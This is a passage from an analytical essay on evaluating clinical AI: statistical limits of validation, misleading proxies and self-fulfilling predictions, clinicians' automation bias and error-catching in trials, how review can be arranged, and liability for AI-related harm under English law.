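This is called the rule of three. With 3,000 clean cases, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or one severe error in 1,000 cases. Over a million uses a year, that would be 1,000 severe errors. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 1,000. Utah requires 250 renewals for each group of drugs before physicians stop checking in advance. If all 250 are clean, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.2%.

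The same rule applies to the safety result from Nairobi. The reported failure rate implies that about 4,600 patients were in the group whose clinical officers had the AI tool, and reviewers linked no deaths or hospital admissions to the tool. This result is compatible with the tool causing such an event in up to about one patient in 1,500. Unaided clinicians might cause these events more often, but finding out would take another large study.

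The rule also generously assumes that reviewers notice every severe error, that future patients will resemble those in the test, and that the software will stay the same. If reviewers notice only half of the severe errors, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

To show that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, a developer would need about 300,000 cases without one. Supporters of the performance view can reply that ordinary cases are an inefficient way to look for rare errors. A developer can instead collect the cases most likely to cause errors, such as heart attacks in young women or drug doses for patients with failing kidneys, and test the software on thousands of those. This works well for dangers somebody has thought of. To find the others, hospitals must pool their experience after the software goes into use, which they can do only if staff recognise errors and report them.

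### Predicting the wrong thing

Software can be very accurate at predicting something that isn't quite what doctors care about. Developers often train it on a proxy that is easier to find in the records than the real target.

Epic's first sepsis model had this problem. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic had also defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but, as Singh said, "we know that clinicians miss sepsis." The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its predictions could be counted as correct when a doctor already suspected sepsis.

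Singh didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. The company's measurements were accurate, but the Michigan team measured something different, which explains much of the gap between their figures.

Ranking patients by a proxy can also put the wrong ones first. An insurer might want to offer nurse home visits to its sickest members, and use software that predicts each person's cost of care next year. Two members have equally severe heart failure. One lives near a hospital, sees a specialist every month and costs $10,000 a year. The other has no car, rarely sees a doctor and costs $2,000. Software that predicts both costs exactly will put the first patient at the top of the list and may leave out the second, who has more to gain from a visit. The software would still get a perfect score in a validation study that compares predicted costs with actual costs.

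The insurer would expose the fault if it checked whether people with the same score are equally sick, using their blood pressure, test results and number of uncontrolled conditions. Better measurement would then solve the problem completely, provided somebody realises that cost and illness are different things.

But a better target can be hard to find. The four-site study used a standard definition of sepsis that requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, and it counted an infection as suspected only if the patient had a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. The study acknowledges that this leaves out any patient with sepsis who was never treated for it. If the software raised an alert for such a patient and staff ignored it, the study would record a false alarm. Physicians could look for these cases by reviewing a sample of the records by hand, but that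 takes a lot of time, and they won't always agree.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) explains when this makes a harmful system look accurate. Its main example is an imaginary cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because the treatment has side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them and keeps treating the rest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has taken the treatment away from the patients it helped. More of them now die within six months,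 as the model predicted.

Treating the patients a model flags can change its measured accuracy. Suppose the model flags 100 patients as likely to die and does not flag another 100. Of the flagged patients, 60 die if they get the treatment and 90 die if they don't. Of the others, 20 die in either case.

| | Everyone treated | Flagged patients not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 60 | 90 |
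| Deaths among 100 other patients | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged patients who die | 60% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 82% |
| Specificity | 67% | 89% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Every accuracy figure in the table improves even though thirty more people die, so a hospital that watched only these figures would think the model was a success. When a model gives only a yes or a no, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

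A model's AUC can also fall because the model helps patients. Suppose that nobody used to get the treatment, and doctors now give it to the patients the model flags. Deaths among those patients fall from 90 to 60 and the AUC drops from 0.85 to 0.71, the reverse of the change in the table. Under the monitoring plan described above, an AUC below 0.72 would send the model back for validation, even though its use saved 30 lives.

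Calibration is more informative, but it can't show whether a model harmed patients either. In the harmful case, the model predicted 60 deaths among the flagged patients and 90 occurred, while in the helpful case it predicted 90 and 60 occurred. A calibration check would find the model miscalibrated in both cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only for patients to whom the treatment made no difference. A well-calibrated model that improves patients' outcomes will therefore look miscalibrated once it is in use.

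Their proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and that doctors previously treated everybody or nobody, which is simpler than practice in real hospitals. Their simulations suggest that the problem doesn't depend on unusual treatments or extreme numbers, but don't show how often it happens in practice. Doctors do make this kind of decision, though. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, scores for small-cell lung cancer exist partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The accuracy of such a score doesn't show whether the treatment would have been futile.

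Sepsis alerts can make the software look more or less accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis in the four-site study, the alert becomes more likely to count as correct. The researchers thought this effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version was introduced and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses treatment that prevents the outcome the software predicted. If an alert leads a doctor to act in time and the patient stays well, a simple count will record the alert as a false alarm.

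Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend an outcome trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and not others. This would expose the imaginary cancer centre's mistake, because more patients would die in the group whose doctors used the model. Such a trial is a form of broad validation, so the performance view already includes the right remedy. But the trial compares care using the model with the care patients otherwise got at the time. If a better treatment arrives five years later and doctors still withhold it from flagged patients, the old result won't measure that harm.

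### Accurate alerts that don't help

Even a correct prediction that doctors take seriously may not help the patient. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which London co-wrote, gives the example of computer-aided detection in cancer screening. These programs can find abnormalities reliably, but many are harmless, so finding them may only lead to worry and unnecessary tests.

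Older mammography software, from before deep learning, marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at. Suppose such a program marks nine out of ten cancers but also puts a false mark on every second mammogram. If ten women in 1,000 have cancer, the radiologist sees nine true marks and 500 false ones. She may get used to dismissing marks and dismiss some of the nine, or she may take them all seriously and call back hundreds of healthy women. A sensitivity of 90% therefore doesn't guarantee that she will find more cancers with the program than without it. Newer software can do better, but it took a clinical trial, MASAI, to show this.

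The clearest evidence comes from an alert that was right almost every time. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of a pop-up warning about acute kidney injury, a sudden drop in how well the kidneys filter blood. The condition has no symptoms, and doctors often overlook it. The alert used a fixed rule, not machine learning, based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing. Doctors define the condition by the same rule, so the alert could hardly be wrong. Of the 6,030 patients in the trial, only 11 turned out not to have a kidney injury, all because of laboratory errors.

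When a doctor opened the record of a patient in the alert group, the warning appeared with a link to suggested tests. For the other patients, the computer recorded the alert without showing it. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those given usual care. The confidence interval rules out a reduction in risk of more than about 7%.

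Doctors did respond to the alert. In the alert group, they recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients, compared with 63% of the others, and ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests. But most acute kidney injury has no proven treatment, so knowing about it sooner may not have let them do much more.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days (59 deaths), compared with 8.6% of patients receiving usual care (33 deaths). Wilson and colleagues found no explanation in the fluids or medicines patients received, or in the number of other alerts on the screen. They noticed the difference between teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after looking at the results, so it could still be due to chance, and they treat it as a question for further research. But the death rate with usual care was the same as at those hospitals in the two years before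 the trial, so the gap was not simply due to an unusually low death rate in the comparison group.

Later studies are a little more encouraging. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, combined an alert with a set of recommended treatments for 2,208 patients and found that care changed but patients did no better. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though kidney injury was less likely to worsen in patients with alerts.

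An outcome trial showed that the alert wasn't working, which a supporter of the performance view could fairly count as a success. But many American health systems and the NHS had introduced such alerts before anyone had good evidence about their effect on patients, and the alert would easily have passed a test of accuracy. McCradden and colleagues cite reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care, though all of those tools had presumably looked promising enough for somebody to fund a trial.

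### Language models outside the exam

Language models do very well on medical exams, but the exams leave out much of what makes real cases hard. *Generative AI and large language models in medicine* (Sufi and Mahmoud, 2026) introduces 34 papers on the subject. In one, GPT-5 scored 92.8% on a standard radiation oncology exam but made substantial errors on real cases, especially those that required details of a particular trial or advice adapted to the patient. In another, a model that picked out important incidental findings from scan reports scored 0.92 out of 1 on reports from the hospital that built it and 0.79 on reports from elsewhere. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but a higher exam score alone wouldn't show that they do.

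Answers for patients can be correct and still be of little use. ChatGPT's answers to standard questions about diabetes in pregnancy were about 92% accurate, but the answers from every model tested in that study were above the reading level recommended for patients. In a study of chronic heart failure, experts liked the content of the answers but gave them a median of only 20% for actionability, which is how clearly an answer sets out what the reader should do. The most complete answers were among the hardest to read.

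Exam writers also include the facts that matter in each case, while a patient at home may not know which facts those are. Suppose a man types that he bumped his head yesterday and now has a headache. He doesn't mention that he takes a blood thinner, because he takes it for his heart. The model may advise him to rest, even if it would have advised him to go straight to hospital if he had mentioned the drug.

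The difference between a model's accuracy and its effect on patients matters most in triage, where the task is to decide how urgently someone needs care. Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has all the facts, and never when it doesn't. If 60% of patients mention everything important, and 80% of those who get the right advice follow it, then 46% of all patients get the right advice and follow it. Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would increase that share to 48%. If the model instead asked better questions, so that 90% of patients mentioned the important facts, the share would rise to 68%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why exam scores can improve quickly without much changing for patients.

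Developers can measure all of this by testing the product with ordinary people who describe their own symptoms, then following up to see what those people did. Few developers have done anything similar. Sufi and Mahmoud cite a review that found only four studies of language models in real clinical use up to April 2025. The Nairobi studies have since added to that number. Another review found that only 3% of studies of AI summaries of medical text had assessed patient safety.

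A good validation result is also harder to rely on when the system is a language model, because the same model can give different answers to the same question even before the company replaces it.

### When measurement isn't enough

A hospital can deal with some of these problems before it switches a system on. Local testing will show how reliable the alerts are on its own wards. Comparing the software's output with patients' actual illness will reveal a bad proxy, and an outcome trial will show whether accurate alerts help patients. If the results are bad, the hospital can decline to buy the product. This requires someone with the judgment to refuse, but not permanent monitoring of the system.

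Once clinical software is in use, a bad validation result helps patients only if somebody can change or stop the software. Wong and colleagues published their findings on the first Epic model in 2021, and Epic released a better version the next year. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports, from Epic's own figures, that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. Some may have had good reasons, since the first version did quite well at certain sites, but it seems unlikely that all of them had checked how well it worked at theirs. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models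 came with a plan for monitoring them after deployment.

Self-fulfilling predictions also need a person to investigate them, because a change in a model's calibration doesn't by itself show whether the model is helping or harming patients. Someone with access to the wards as well as the data has to find out which treatments doctors started or stopped because of the model.

An independent safety board reviewed the kidney trial's results four times while the trial was running. The analyses combined all six hospitals, and the two where more patients died had only 13% of the patients, so the extra deaths there barely showed in the total. If the board had looked at each hospital separately, it might have seen them sooner, and somebody would then have had to decide whether to turn off the alert in two hospitals based on a few dozen deaths.

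Hospitals face the same kind of decision with rare errors. Suppose a system contributes to one patient's death in its first 3,000 uses. The best estimate of the risk is that same rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one death in 120,000 uses to one in 540. At the low end, the system might be much safer than the doctors it helps, while at the high end most hospitals would want to switch it off that day. More data would narrow the range, but the hospital could get it only by using the system on more patients. Pausing the system after any such death would allow time for an investigation, but somebody would still have to decide whether it was safe to turn it back on.

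## Whether clinicians catch the errors of AI systems

Most rules and guidance on clinical AI rely on clinicians to check its output. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. According to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals, the European law requires hospitals to name qualified people to supervise each high-risk system and to give them the power to switch it off. These rules protect patients only if reviewers do more good by correcting the software's errors than harm by overruling it when it is right.

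### How review changes the error rate

Suppose a system gets a share e of its outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of those errors, but she also spoils a share w of the correct outputs by changing them. The error rate after review is:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

If she corrects 40% of the errors and spoils 3% of the correct outputs, 1,000 cases turn out like this:

| | System wrong in 15% of cases | System wrong in 5% of cases |
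|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 150 | 50 |
| Errors she corrects | 60 | 20 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 26 | 29 |
| Errors after review | 116 (11.6%) | 59 (5.9%) |

Review lowers the error rate only if the system's own error rate, e, is above w ÷ (w + d), where w is the share of correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong and d is the share of errors she corrects. That threshold is about 7% here, so the same reviewer improves the worse system but adds errors to the better one, which gives her fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil.

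The formula treats all errors as equally bad. With the better system, the reviewer removes 20 errors and adds 29. She still reduces harm if the errors she removes are, on average, more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the ones she adds, as when she stops 20 fatal doses but orders 29 unnecessary blood tests.

It also assumes that d and w stay the same however good the software is. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs, and then miss the errors it does make. If the reviewer of the better system caught only 20% of its errors, the final error rate would be 6.9%.

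*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses a related formula in which the clinician follows the software with a fixed probability and otherwise uses her own judgement. The combined error rate is a weighted average of the software's error rate and her own. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, she is wrong in 15%, and she overrules it 30% of the time, the combined rate is 8%. To make fewer errors than either she or the software would alone, she has to overrule wrong outputs more often than right ones.

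Tajima estimates that software must be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10% when novice nurses use it for complex tasks. But the data on how far people rely on software came from online workers predicting the outcomes of speed dates, so the 89% is only an illustration.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often clinicians catch AI errors by planting some in the AI's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into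 three of the six recommendations.

The doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the doctors did as well on those as the other group did, they got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with errors. That figure probably overstates how well they caught errors, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and some may have avoided the bad advice by never reading it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

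Radiologists did much worse in an earlier experiment that Sánchez describes. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced readers still fell from 82% to 46%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found a strong protective effect of training, though the sample was very small and the simulation used written descriptions of scans.

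Telling clinicians to distrust the software wouldn't necessarily help, because they also benefit from following its advice. Tajima cites a study of 223 doctors and nurses who assessed wounds. Correct advice multiplied their odds of a correct decision by about ten, and incorrect advice made them less accurate.

Software that is wrong in 30% or 50% of cases is far worse than most hospitals would knowingly buy. Participants who noticed several errors may have become suspicious of the software's other answers, in which case doctors using a better system would catch a smaller share of its errors. But a doctor with a real patient can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, and has more reason to take care.

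Evidence from real clinics is limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. This doesn't show that they would have caught a mistake, since the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot. In the Nairobi trial, the larger problem seems to have been too little reliance, since clinical officers often didn't fully follow sound advice.

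### Doctor, software or both

AI usually helps doctors, at least on short-term measures, but whether doctors help AI is a separate question. Strong and colleagues found 87 studies comparing clinicians with and without AI, and 76 favoured those with it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, are more cautious about language models. Combining two studies, they found that the models raised doctors' scores by about five percentage points, but the plausible range for a new setting was from 32 points worse to 41 points better.

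A rule that requires a doctor to approve every output depends on whether doctors catch the software's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), people who were better than the software did even better with its help, but when the software was better, adding a person made the results worse than the software's alone.

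*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same experiments and found that participants typically attended a single session and had little opportunity to learn when the software was reliable. A radiologist who uses one product for a year might do better than these participants did, provided she finds out which of her decisions were wrong.

Newer medical studies mostly fit the same pattern. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists two studies besides the GPT-4 trial described earlier that measured doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians used a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs.

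| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how to manage patients in five written cases (GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Including the right diagnosis in a list of ten for difficult published cases (PaLM 2) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Diagnosing written cases with the system built by Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

In all three studies, doctors did better with AI than without it, but never better than the AI alone. The gaps between doctors using GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone were small, and Everett and colleagues could not rule out chance. The models in these studies are old. OpenAI's o1, which has also been overtaken, scored 89% on a set of management questions, compared with 34% for doctors. As models improve, doctors have fewer errors to catch, and the case for checking every answer gets weaker.

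In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues take this argument furthest. They expect AI working alone to provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, in tasks such as diagnosis and managing chronic disease. They argue that keeping a doctor to correct errors will probably make the AI's performance worse, partly because people, especially highly trained experts, tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

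John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, disagreed in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He may be right about what patients want, but their preference doesn't establish which arrangement harms fewer of them.

A better objection is that most of these studies used written cases, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. A written case gives the doctor and the software the same facts. In a hospital, the doctor may know things that nobody has entered into the software, such as that a patient is grey and sweating or never takes her tablets. The studies therefore leave out one of the main reasons to have a doctor check the software. They also leave out the interruptions and tiredness that make a doctor's checks worse, so they could either underestimate or overestimate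 how well doctors catch errors.

### Loss of skill

Using the software may also make reviewers worse at their job. Emanuel and colleagues give the example of endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Their own skill at detecting growths appeared to erode after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy, according to a Medical Economics report on a 2025 study.

A drop in detection after AI arrives suggests that the software is the cause but doesn't prove it. Later patients may have had fewer growths, or doctors may have had less time for each examination. If doctors chose when to use the AI, the examinations they did without it may also have differed from the earlier ones. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for some months and then test both groups without it. Even with a firm result for colonoscopy, we wouldn't know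 how quickly a GP loses the ability to question a language model's answers.

Even a small loss can matter. Suppose that the reviewer of the system with a 15% error rate used to correct 40% of its errors and spoil 3% of its correct outputs. After a few years of relying on it, she corrects 30% and spoils 4%. The error rate after review rises from 11.6% to 13.9%. Nobody would see this in the software's own test results, which haven't changed.

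*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* recommends that doctors keep up their skills by setting aside time to practise without AI and by using simulated cases. Simulation seems the better choice where the AI is known to help, because practising without AI on real patients would worsen their care.

### The reviewer's dilemma

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *The BMJ* that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. They describe an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what she thinks is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy and further unnecessary treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her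 decision and reassure the patient. If the software was right, her decision will have delayed the patient's treatment, and she may be liable.

The two risks are unequal for the doctor. If two of every 100 patients like this one have cancer, a doctor who accepts every warning will order 98 unnecessary biopsies, and most of those patients will be too relieved by the result to complain. If she overrides every warning, two patients will have a delayed diagnosis and a record showing that the software was right. A doctor who wants to protect herself will order the biopsies, even if she thinks her patients would be better off without them.

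When the software calls a nodule harmless but the doctor is worried, overruling the software is easier, because ordering a biopsy is easy to defend. This suggests that reviewers will be better at catching missed disease than at stopping false alarms. A hospital that counted only missed cancers could conclude that its oversight was working well while needless biopsies increased.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues also say that the arrangement assumes doctors can reliably detect the errors of complex systems while looking after patients. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) had already warned against depending on human watchfulness. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) argues that time pressure and automation bias often reduce oversight to a cursory approval.

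These are arguments by doctors and researchers, and none measures how much harm sign-off fails to prevent. But the experiments support the claim that sign-off isn't a failsafe. A reviewer who wrongly changes 3% of correct outputs can't reduce a system's error rate from 5% to below about 2.9%, even if she catches all its errors. The claim about responsibility, which is close to Lawton and colleagues' warning about liability sinks, is harder to test because it depends on what hospitals and courts do after an injury.

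Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a proposal by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen for making review more than a formality. Under the proposal, a reviewer needs to know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice. The endocrinologist might have all of that and still face the same dilemma, because she would be held responsible if she overrode a correct warning. The hospital would also have to promise that a reasonable, documented override won't count against her.

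### Better ways to arrange the review

A clinic can have the clinician decide before she sees the software's answer, so that it can't influence her first judgement. If a doctor is wrong in 15% of yes-or-no decisions, the software is wrong in 10%, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on a wrong answer in only 1.5% of cases. They will disagree in 22%, and those cases can go to another doctor. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people and software tended to make different mistakes. The study used only written cases, and few clinics have several doctors to spare for each patient.

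Everett and colleagues had some physicians answer before seeing the AI's answers and others see the AI's answers first. Overall, the first group scored 82% and the second 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's answers first scored about nine points higher. Among those who answered first, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12.

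There are two reasons not to give up on independent reading, even though this result looks bad for it. First, the AI's advice in the trial was usually good, and an independent first reading is meant to protect patients when the advice is bad. Second, the software wasn't independent when physicians answered first, because it received their answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A second opinion that repeats the physician's mistake is of little use, so the software should also produce its answer before it receives the physician's.

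Reviewers could instead check only the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the system that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases marks 200 cases as uncertain, including 35 of the errors. A reviewer who checks only those 200, and is as accurate as before, corrects 14 errors and wrongly changes about five correct outputs. The final error rate is 4.1%, lower than with no review (5%) or review of everything (5.9%). If the extra time per case lets her catch 60% of the errors she sees, the rate falls to 3.4%. But if the marks are no better than random and her accuracy doesn't improve, the rate is about 5.2%.

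In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning of this kind. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

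The result is encouraging, but the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. If all the models learned the same outdated guideline, they will agree on the wrong dose, and the doctor will see a green light.

Under sampling audits, bedside doctors no longer do most of the checking. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes proposals by the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who doubts that rushed clinicians can provide the oversight that current rules depend on, especially in poorly funded clinics. For now, he wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles. In the long term, he wants regulators to test how AI performs with minimal human oversight and rely on spot checks after release.

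An audit can't help a patient whose case isn't in the sample or whose treatment is over by the time the auditor reviews the case. Audits also tend to miss rare faults, as the figures for Utah's monthly checks showed. But an auditor with time, the later test results and no stake in the original decision can judge a case much better than a doctor between two appointments. Audits have less direct evidence behind them than warnings do, and a trial would be needed to show whether they can safely replace sign-off.

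Audits could also measure the reviewers. A hospital could run 50 stored cases with known errors through a training copy of the system and count how many errors its staff correct. If they corrected 20, the best estimate of d would be 40%, with a confidence interval from about 28% to 54%. Mixing in a few hundred correct outputs would give an estimate of w. The hospital would then know whether review was lowering its error rate, although staff may try harder than usual if they know they are being tested.

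### Removing the reviewer

These findings weaken the case for treating a clinician's signature as proof of accountability. Doctors miss many planted errors, even after training, and with good software their corrections may do more harm than good. A regulator that requires only sign-off makes clinicians answerable for errors without showing that they can catch them.

Supporters of the performance view can't conclude from this that software is safe by itself. Most of the comparisons measured scores on written cases and did not follow patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also cites a test of 31 language models on 100 real requests for specialist advice, in which up to 22.2% of cases had recommendations with the potential for severe harm. Newer models may do better, but a doctor who scored lower than the AI on average could still have stopped some of these potentially harmful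 recommendations.

Reviewers can also notice that the software has developed a fault, a benefit that the error formula leaves out. Suppose an update makes it give the same wrong dose to everyone with kidney disease. If reviewers have a 40% chance of catching each wrong dose, they have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one of the first ten. If somebody then reports the error and the hospital checks the other patients, even reviewers who miss most errors can protect many people. The chance is lower if the error is hard to see, because everyone may miss it for the same reason. And if each doctor corrects the dose without reporting it, the software will keep making the mistake.

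A hospital that wants to drop routine sign-off would need to replace the warnings that sign-off provides, such as with frequent audits and an easy way for pharmacists and patients to report problems. It would also need a trial that randomly assigned patients to software alone, sign-off on every case, or review of uncertain cases only, and counted injuries in each group. Until such a trial exists for a particular task, reviewing only uncertain cases is a reasonable compromise where the software identifies those cases well.

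## Whether legal liability makes clinical AI safer

When the software and its reviewer both miss something, the injured patient may sue for compensation. The prospect of paying might make hospitals and developers more careful, but that depends on whether the people who could have prevented the injury expect to pay for it. In Britain, the hospital will usually pay for an AI error, even when the fault was in the software.

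### The claim against the radiologist

Imagine a patient at an NHS hospital in England. Software marks her chest scan as clear, and the radiologist who checks it agrees. Eighteen months later, she learns that she has lung cancer and that a tumour was visible on the first scan.

Her most obvious option is a negligence claim. She has to prove that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, that he fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused her harm. The duty is easy to establish, since doctors owe one to their patients. English courts judge the standard by the Bolam test, under which a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what he did. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis.

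Courts have had little chance to apply these tests to AI. The nearest thing to an official answer is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms, which mainly concludes that existing English law can deal with most disputes about AI. The final version is dated 7 July 2026 and followed a public consultation early in the year. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement doesn't bind any court.

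The law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains how liability would work for injured patients. Nobody can sue the software, because it has no legal personality. In a claim against a radiologist, expert witnesses would tell the court what a reasonable radiologist should have done with the same software and kind of scan. The radiologist could be found negligent if he didn't understand the tool well enough or approved its answer without properly looking at the scan. If relying on the tool was reasonable, he wasn't negligent, and the claim against him fails.

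Even if a doctor negligently delays treatment, the patient has to show that the delay probably caused her harm. She can do so if prompt treatment would have given her a 60% chance of a cure, but not if it would have given her a 40% chance, even if the delay cut that chance to almost nothing. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay reduced his chance of survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two.

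The rule against claims for a lost chance of survival weakens the pressure on anyone whose software misses aggressive cancers. If the software missed 100 cancers like the one in *Gregg v Scott*, about 17 more people would die, but none of them could win such a claim.

According to Clyde & Co, it may also be hard in practice to show what result proper use of an AI tool would have produced. For example, the developer may have replaced the version that read a scan, so nobody can run the scan through it again.

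### The hospital and the developer

The hospital is easier to sue than the radiologist. It is liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for instance by buying an unsuitable tool or failing to train the people who use it. An NHS hospital also has a "non-delegable" duty of care, which means it stays responsible for care even when someone else provides part of it. Clyde & Co therefore think a hospital is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the software was defective.

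A non-delegable duty may not help a patient when everybody was careful, because it normally requires only reasonable care, not a good result. Suppose the hospital tested the software, trained its staff and had no reason to suspect a fault, and the radiologist read the scan sensibly. The patient would have to argue that the software's mistake was itself a failure of care, although software can't be negligent in the way a doctor can. It isn't clear that a court would agree.

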